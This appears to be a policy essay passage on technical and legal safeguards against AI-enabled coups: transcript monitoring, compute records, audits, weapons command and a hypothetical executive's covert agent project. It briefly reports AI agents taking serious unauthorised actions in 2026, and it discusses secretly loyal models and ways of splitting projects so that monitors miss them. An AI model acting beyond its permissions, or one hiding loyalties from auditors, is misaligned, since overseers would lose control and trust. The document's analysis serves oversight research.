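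*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes logs of this kind for all internal use of frontier models, to catch AI that schemes. The same logs would also show what an executive had asked for, but they are hard to review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most about one transcript in a million on the company's most-used internal platform. The monitors are also meant to catch misbehaving agents, so an agent that faithfully carries out its boss's plan might never trigger one.

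Records of computing power contain less detail but are harder to fake, since a large project needs many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines ways to build monitoring into the chips. Reports from such chips could expose trade secrets or military plans, and a government could abuse a central reporting system to obtain sensitive information or disrupt legitimate work. A meter that reported only totals would expose much less, but it would also provide less information about what the chips were doing.

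Outsiders rarely get to check these figures. In late 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had also planned to verify how much computing power went to safety. According to Pistillo and colleagues, that check was dropped midway, and redactions covered most of the decisive evidence.

Companies can use their own auditors too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logs, monitoring systems, code and infrastructure among the evidence auditors could examine, and covers both in-house teams and outside providers. As with alignment audits, an in-house team would need protection from the chief executive, for example by reporting to the board. Companies also have a reason to limit what they record, because a court can subpoena the records.

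Longview Philanthropy wants to fund work towards treating governments' AI chat logs and the traces that AI agents leave as official records, which officials would have to keep. It says the rules should also limit what the records can be used for and give judges control over access. Without such limits, a leader could search the records for disloyal civil servants.

### Audits that protect secrets

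A legislature may need to know how an intelligence agency uses AI without learning the names of the agency's sources. In a privacy-preserving audit, the agency's logs stay where they are. The auditor submits a question, such as how many searches last month concerned sitting judges, and software runs it against the logs and returns only the answer.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two uses of privacy-enhancing software from OpenMined, the non-profit that received the audit grants discussed earlier. One was to examine how social media companies recommend content, and the other was to evaluate frontier models with the UK's AI Safety Institute. The software has therefore been used in practice, but neither case involved a government trying to hide its own conduct.

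The answers can be wrong or useless. If the agency left some of its activity out of the logs, the software will count only the rest. The agency may also be able to veto questions. Some systems add random noise to each answer so that nobody can work out facts about one person. If the noise typically changes a count by ten, the auditor will notice 4,000 searches about judges but not three searches about the one judge hearing a case against the president.

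*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that the auditing be done by a combination of audit units inside American agencies, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central body for the most important systems. These auditors would not be equally useful against a president, because the Government Accountability Office works for Congress, while the president can remove most inspectors general. The article models the central body on the office that reviews major regulations, which is part of the president's executive office. A central body located there would be well placed to catch a rogue agency but not the president.

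### Who commands autonomous weapons

Davidson and colleagues propose two designs to prevent any one person from controlling enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. In the first, each junior officer commands a small group of weapons, so a general can use a large force only by going through human subordinates, who may refuse. In the second, a large force acts as a single group, but it follows orders only after several people approve them. A bigger change of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

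The first design gives up some of the speed and coordination that make autonomous weapons attractive. The second keeps the coordination but gives an enemy a reason to kill or isolate the approvers. An army would probably want an emergency exception for when the approvers are dead or cut off, and a plotter would then try to create that emergency.

They also propose an off-switch that humans can operate remotely and that doesn't rely on a neural network behaving as intended. This would help against weapons with a secret loyalty. But a plotter who held the switch could use it on the units that opposed him. Requiring several people to operate it would reduce that danger but also make the switch slower to use.

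Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that recognises an enemy's markers and fails to attack, even though it passed every test. Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage from one such product, unless they all used the same AI company's models to design their weapons.

The United States is making some of these choices now. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on plans for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A single command need not put all its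 weapons under one person, but its founders will have to decide who can give which orders.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) sets out four properties of a system that preserves human authority: people can override its output, they can see what produced it, difficult cases go to more senior reviewers, and the output can't trigger force directly. A system could keep humans in the loop in all four ways and still let one general command every drone in the country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes closer to this problem when he worries about too few "fingers on the button", as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

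An army can't count on the model to refuse, either. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers its general-access models, and that the company wouldn't necessarily train a military model on it. Anthropic refused to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the article argues that such questions shouldn't depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive.

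### An executive's private project

A hypothetical company runs 30,000 AI agents at a time, about as many as Anthropic reported in August 2026. Its chief executive secretly assigns 9,000 of them, or 30%, to work out which legislators and generals would back him if he defied the government, and what pressure might sway the others. The agents do exactly as he says. Company rules require three approvals for any project that uses more than 5% of the computing power.

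| Safeguard | Catches the project if | Misses it if |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | The rule adds up everything that one person has ordered | He splits it into ten projects of 3% each |
| Records of computing power | Declared work accounts for only 70% of what the chips did | He books the time as routine model testing |
| Random checks of transcripts | Reviewers can follow a project across many tasks | Each task looks like ordinary lobbying research |
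| Privacy-preserving audit | An outsider may ask how much work concerned named legislators | The company withholds the logs as confidential legal advice |
| Weapons command rules | He tries to give orders to military systems | The project never gets beyond planning |

The size of his project makes it easier to detect. If reviewers read 50 transcripts chosen at random and 30% of all transcripts come from the project, the chance that they see none of it is $0.7^{50}$, less than one in 50 million. If he used only 30 agents, or 0.1% of the total, the chance that they see any of it would be about 5%. So even a tiny amount of human review could expose a very large project, as long as the sample is random. A sample drawn only from transcripts the monitors had flagged might contain none of it.

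Reviewers who find the project still need the power to stop it. In one incident at OpenAI that didn't involve a plotter, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but shutting down the run took another two and a half hours. In that time, 9,000 agents could do 22,500 hours of work, which would take one full-time employee about 11 years. A chief executive could also order the staff to leave the project alone, so the board would need its own way to cut off the computing power.

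A company could find some of these gaps by rehearsing the attack, which Davidson and colleagues call system-level stress-testing. Testers try to get hold of a model without guardrails and to plant a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible and with all the defences running. They could also try to misdirect the company's agents, and would probably discover that they can split a project into ten parts. The test would be less realistic if staff knew that the "executive" giving the orders couldn't fire them. The results would also help a real plotter, so the board or an outside auditor should receive them first.

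### Sharing the strongest capabilities

Oversight is difficult if the overseers have much weaker AI than the people they oversee. Davidson and colleagues therefore want trusted bodies to have the same access to AI as the head of state and the company's executives. How widely to share access depends on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
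| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Staff on several teams, auditors and outside evaluators |
| Strategy and political analysis | The public where possible, and otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

They want trusted outsiders at least to see how insiders use any capability a company won't share. Access to the model may not be enough, because results also depend on computing power, so a board member with one agent could do far less than a chief executive with 9,000.

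*Could a company overpower nations* suggests a blunter rule that would require a company to sell any model it uses internally and have a third party check that it does. This would prevent a company from secretly keeping the best model for itself, but it would also let criminals buy a model that is good at hacking.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced that conflict in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit security holes on its own. Anthropic limited access to its own staff and a few customers. It later let the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, use the model for defence.

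The case for the restriction is that attackers need to find only one security hole, while defenders may need years to fix theirs. Giving defenders a head start reduces the harm when rival companies or open models catch up. The restriction also fits the advice in the table on hacking. It could make a coup harder, since one of the routes Davidson and colleagues describe depends on hacking an army's AI systems before anyone has secured them. The project also created working relationships between an AI company and the firms that run important infrastructure, which might help in an emergency.

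On the other hand, a private company decided, without agreed public criteria, which infrastructure mattered and whom to trust with a capability that would interest any state. A country that can't secure its own networks without permission from an American company has lost some of its independence. A plotter can also see from the arrangement whom to infiltrate or pressure. Anthropic's own staff, the group that worries Davidson and colleagues most, had the freest access.

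If rivals can catch up within months, both the exclusive access and the defenders' head start will be short. Restricting Mythos was probably right while critical systems had many security holes that it could find. The arrangement was weaker in its oversight of insiders. For defensive hacking, Davidson and colleagues recommend that several parties monitor the work, that no individual be the only one to know about an important hole, and that an AI company's defensive team exclude executives and others who could easily plant a secret loyalty in its AI. A company could adopt all of these measures without giving criminals access. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, and a date for reviewing them, would also partly answer the objection about private power.

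### Surveillance and tools for citizens

Governments and companies already collect more data than they can analyse. Longview Philanthropy fears that AI will make it cheap to watch every political opponent, from protesters to judges, and thinks near-total surveillance may already be possible in rich countries. It suggests mostly legal remedies, such as model statutes and a duty to disclose what governments buy from data brokers. Amodei has called for new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. Engineers could build search systems that reveal less, such as a camera network that reports only matches with a court-approved list and deletes everything else, although officials could later lengthen the list.

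Longview also wants AI tools that would give every journalist, judge and legislative staffer the equivalent of an expert research team. A reporter might use one to compare thousands of government contracts and notice that a single supplier runs most of the army's drones. The market may not supply such tools by itself. The tools could also mislead their users, especially if the company under investigation built the model. Longview therefore suggests testing whether models are accurate, suitably uncertain and faithful to their users.

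### Which parts are technical research

Most of these proposals have a technical part and a legal or organisational part, and only the technical part counts as technical AI safety research.

| Proposal | Technical research | Law, policy or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Split keys, tests for careless approval | Choosing the decisions and the approvers |
| Records | Complete logs, chip meters, analysis of millions of transcripts | Rules on keeping and reading them |
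| Privacy-preserving audits | Software that answers questions without exposing data | The auditor's right to ask |
| Weapons command | Secure joint orders, off-switches, tests of large groups of weapons | The chain of command |
| Shared access | Secure access for auditors, tests of dangerous capabilities | Deciding whom to trust |
| Stress-testing | Nearly all of it | Protecting the testers from reprisals |
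| Limits on surveillance | Search systems that reveal less | Statutes and disclosure |
| Tools for citizens | Tests of accuracy and faithfulness, the tools themselves | Paying for them |

Little of the existing technical work would pass the strict rule. Pistillo and colleagues write about losing control of misaligned AI, *AuthorityLens* concerns the security of agents in general, and Beers and Toner want outside scrutiny of AI for many reasons. Such work may be easy to adapt. For example, a test in which researchers hide faulty experiments among the proposals an approver reviews would count as dedicated work if they hid a chief executive's private project instead.

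## Whether the share should be larger

Technical research on human power concentration probably deserves more than about 1% of the field's effort, though nobody can yet say how much more. A small share could still be right if misaligned AI is by far the greater danger, or if engineers can do little about people who seek power.

### Average and marginal effort

Deciding where the next researcher should go requires comparing how much that person would add to each problem, which economists call the marginal effect. The next researcher can add more to one problem even when researchers working on another contribute more on average.

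Suppose 98 researchers work on misaligned AI and two work on human power concentration. Suppose also that, starting from one researcher, each doubling of the number working on a problem adds ten points of good for misaligned AI and one point for power concentration.

| | Misaligned AI | Human power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 98 | 2 |
| Total good | 66 points | 1 point |
| Average per researcher | 0.67 | 0.50 |
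| Effect of moving one researcher from the first problem to the second | −0.15 | +0.58 |

The misalignment researchers do more good on average. But moving one of them to power concentration would add about four times as much good as it took away from misalignment work, because one person makes a much bigger difference to a team of two than to a team of 98. Further moves would keep increasing the total good done until nine of the 100 researchers worked on power concentration.

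More generally, if a doubling is worth $a$ points for misaligned AI and $b$ points for power concentration, the best share for power concentration is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

A share of 1% is then right only if $a$ is 99 times as large as $b$. Someone could believe that, but it is a much stronger claim than saying misaligned AI is the bigger danger.

The example assumes that the first people to work on a problem achieve the most, which may be false for a problem this new. A staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving rated the risk as at least as great as that of AI takeover, in a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, the post that introduced the careers guide on power concentration. The commenter hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027, but expected "rough going for the first 50 people", because they would have to spend much of their time working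 out what the problem is. About a dozen people may now work on it full time, and ten times that number would be roughly 9% of the AI safety field.

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to bear the risk in mind and work on something else for now. Nobody knows what works because so few people have tried anything, and a badly executed plan could backfire. But 80,000 Hours thinks working on the problem is probably the best option for people who are well placed to do so.

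### What people at the 2026 summit wanted

The most direct evidence of what the field's leaders want comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small event the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people working on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

Respondents rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, the highest of any risk listed, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more" for it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

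That negative score is weak, because it adds up to only about eight points across 59 people and a few different answers would have erased it. It also combines two groups with opposite leanings. Respondents who thought AI would probably be able to do over 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned substantially towards fewer. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years may think there is no time to move experienced alignment researchers to a new subject.

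One respondent thought that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism but were themselves a likely source of an authoritarian state. This is a good reason for outsiders to concentrate on the risk of an authoritarian state. Another respondent considered all the risks extremely important and rated them mainly by how neglected they were.

The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three of 14. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had used all three choices, the average option would have received 21%. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

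The survey therefore supports more work on human takeover, but it doesn't show whether that work should be technical, because the question about sub-fields covered every risk at once. A respondent might have wanted lobbyists to slow down the development of misaligned AI and engineers to search for secret loyalties, and the published totals wouldn't show that preference.

In a separate poll at the same summit, 16 people ranked the areas where a highly capable person who could work productively on anything should go. They put human power concentration first and misaligned AI second. The person who ran the poll warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed, and guessed that misalignment and other AI safety work still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as power concentration, after adjusting for quality. The two polls drew on the same small group, so they are hardly independent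 evidence.

### Objections to the survey

A critic of the published results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The critic estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put some of them on the reading list.

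One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser also accepted that some people had answered after reading the memos. But the organisers had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and memos on the dangers of obedient AI did well, while some that the organisers had promoted did worse. The organiser thought that many people would already have had opinions on the subject, and that many had probably answered before reading any memos, though there was no complete data to prove this.

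This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the memos created the result. It is a weaker defence against the charge that the summit selected people who already agreed, since they would also have voted for memos that matched their views. Another critic listed five schools of thought that the summit might have underrepresented, including academic machine learning and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

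The critic's remaining objection was that the question is ambiguous. Some people may have voted for more of everything because they wanted the whole field to grow, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another. The organiser's reply didn't address this, but the ambiguity probably matters less than the selection. Each person rated both risks, so wanting everything to grow would have raised both scores and doesn't easily explain the 0.92-point gap between human takeover and misaligned AI.

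Fashion might also explain part of the result. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) finds some good reasons why people who care most about the far future now worry more about dangers such as power concentration. Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago. AI has advanced quickly but steadily, which gives ambitious people time to see what is coming and plan, though perhaps not enough time for governments to adapt. American checks and balances also look weaker than she would have expected at this stage.

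But she also suspects that turmoil at OpenAI made power-seeking more vivid without making it more likely, and that concern about power concentration attracts allies who would find talk of extinction implausible. She has moved power concentration up her own list somewhat, but worries that she is partly deferring to the mood around her, a worry that also applies to readers of the survey.

### Whether misaligned AI would come first, or be worse

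One argument for keeping the share small is that a misaligned AI might take over before any person could, or might do more harm than a person who took over. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) tentatively argues that a human takeover would do more harm. He starts from the view that the AI systems of the time were kinder and more honest than most people, because developers reward them for such behaviour, whereas evolution often rewarded human selfishness.

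The right comparison, though, is between the AI systems and the people that would seize power, since most of either never would. An AI that took over would be one whose training had failed in some important way. Davidson thinks the training might have failed only to make it accept human control, leaving its other values fairly decent. A person who took over would probably be unusually ruthless, and people are more prone than AI systems to revenge and sadism. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, unless the ruler followed AI advice.

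He admits that future systems may be less kind. Developers increasingly train models on long tasks with automatic scoring, which rewards completing the task whether or not the model is considerate. One reader who replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that such training often produces goals that nobody intended and that could be alien to people. The same reader thought AI takeover much more likely than human takeover to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Another answered that no one has ever had absolute power, so we don't know what people would do with it, and that a dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might kill most of the population.

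The strongest argument on that side is the first reader's reply that people living under a dictatorship might one day escape it, while extinction is permanent. 80,000 Hours weakens the contrast by pointing out that an AI-run state could preserve a dictator's values after his death. Even so, a small chance of recovery is better than none, so it seems reasonable to regard human takeover as somewhat less bad on average, though this is very uncertain.

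Supporters of more work on coups have argued that human takeover is neglected enough to deserve more effort, even if it would be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. A critic objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between developers, in which case stopping the human takeover could do harm.

Suppose AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and human takeover destroys a fraction $h$. Let $q$ be the probability that a human takeover replaces an AI takeover, with the remaining probability that it replaces a future in which nobody takes over. The expected gain from the human takeover is then

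$$q(1-h) - (1-q)h = q - h$$

If $h$ is 0.1, humanity is better off with the human takeover when $q$ is 0.25 and worse off when $q$ is 0.05.

The reply to the critic was that $q$ is probably low. If a plotter seizes power with AI and keeps it, the AI must have followed instructions, so alignment was going fairly well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. A race between countries might also continue after a coup in one of them. These points don't settle the value of $q$, but they show why one can't simply assume that a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover.

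A plot could also cause the AI takeover it was supposed to prevent. The plotter would have to train AI to hide its loyalty, get it past the auditors, and follow the AI's plans without letting other people check them. A misaligned AI could exploit this by helping several ambitious people against one another and gaining influence each time. It may be unclear which danger comes first, because the same events could lead to both.

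### Whether law and policy would do more

Many of the most promising defences against power grabs are legal or political, so someone could agree that the problem needs more people without wanting any of them to be engineers. Testing models would not help a parliament decide, for example, how to tax a company that earns most of the nation's income. At least one technical researcher in the area suspects that policy will matter most, and considers concentrated economic power the hardest part for technical people to affect.

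However, AI could weaken existing laws because they depend on people to uphold them. Democracies mostly avoid coups because citizens accept the government as legitimate, institutions can block one another, and soldiers and officials have professional standards. Once AI systems replace those soldiers and officials, constitutional limits may go unenforced unless engineers have trained the systems to uphold them.

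Policy can also shift the danger from one group to another. 80,000 Hours notes that stronger government oversight of AI companies may make a coup by an executive harder and a coup by officials easier. It considers some technical measures, including alignment audits and better internal security, "quite tractable". Powerful people could remove technical safeguards, but they could also remove laws.

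Few researchers have to choose between law and engineering. Somebody trained in machine learning is unlikely to become a constitutional lawyer, but could move from one kind of model testing to another. Whether the technical share should be larger therefore depends on whether the next person to study accidental hidden goals would do more good by studying planted ones. They probably would, because so few people study planted goals. The techniques overlap, so the move might set back misalignment research very little.

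This argument supports a modest increase better than a large one. Once a few good teams had tested whether existing audits catch planted loyalties, the next team would have less to add. The tests might also show that these audits work well enough. If so, the dedicated share could reasonably fall again.

It is also possible that nothing would work. 80,000 Hours concedes that if one developer had AI vastly better than anyone else's, that developer might decide alone what happened next. But it answers that nobody knows whether such a gap will appear, and that most powerful people have a reason to support safeguards now because they have a lot to lose if somebody else gains that lead first.

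### Whether publicity would give people ideas

Warning people about AI-enabled coups also tells potential plotters that such coups may be possible. According to 80,000 Hours, publicity might also prompt people who would benefit from concentrated power to organise against the safeguards, and might prompt leaders to try to seize power first if they believed their rivals were plotting. A leader who took the threat seriously could also make it worse by putting his own allies in charge of AI companies.

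These are good reasons to be careful about what to publish, but they apply more strongly to some kinds of work than others. 80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". It also recommends work that a plotter would find hard to exploit, such as alignment audits and transparency measures, and contrasts this with detailed descriptions of how a takeover could happen.

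If this is right, fear of publicity is a reason to make work on power concentration more technical. A plotter would learn little from a better method for finding hidden loyalties in AI models, except that someone is looking for them. Building secretly loyal models for testing is an exception, because the same techniques could help a plotter.

The basic idea is also already public. Davidson and colleagues described several routes to a coup in April 2025, and executives at AI companies can presumably think of others. Another paper on detection adds little to what they know, while a step-by-step plan for getting past a particular company's controls might add a lot.

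### Whether spreading control would worsen racing and misuse

Concentrated power would have some advantages for safety. 80,000 Hours points out that a single AI developer would have no rivals to race against and less temptation to skimp on testing. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. Fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons.

The argument about weapons is the hardest to answer. If future AI can cheaply design a weapon that kills millions, and no good defence exists, someone has to prevent the most capable models from spreading, which requires a good deal of power. Other measures might not be enough, because stronger defences would have to work against every such weapon, deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying, and the materials to be restricted might be ordinary laboratory supplies.

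80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and progress on alignment could manage these risks without a dictator. It also expects that a struggle to become the only power would itself be dangerous, because everyone would have more to gain by winning and more to lose by coming second. A developer that expects the winner to rule everyone has a strong reason to cut corners. 80,000 Hours doesn't claim to know whether concentrated power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall.

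Many people can have a say over a few powerful AI systems without everyone having their own. A legislature could decide what a single national system may do, much as it controls a single national army. Someone worried about bioweapons could therefore support restricted access while insisting on outside auditors, shared approval of orders and models that refuse to help with a coup.

Most of the technical research on power grabs fits that second approach. Searching for secret loyalties, keeping tamper-proof logs and training models to obey the law don't give anyone dangerous capabilities. The objection applies mainly to open models and to sharing the strongest systems widely, where it deserves a lot of weight. It would justify not funding those projects, but it wouldn't justify withholding money from the rest of the agenda.

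### After the incidents of summer 2026

Some of the people who stated these priorities may think differently now, because all the statements predate the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents had taken serious unauthorised actions. The summit's attendees answered in February, and Hutchinson wrote in May that alignment looked more promising than people had once expected.

Neither survey seems to have been repeated, so the February scores are best read as opinions from before the disclosures. There also seems to be no documented case of a funder or research group shifting effort between human power grabs and misaligned AI because of the incidents.

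The incidents are a reason to doubt that future AI systems will be as well behaved as the ones Davidson had in mind in early 2025, and so to give misalignment more weight than he did.
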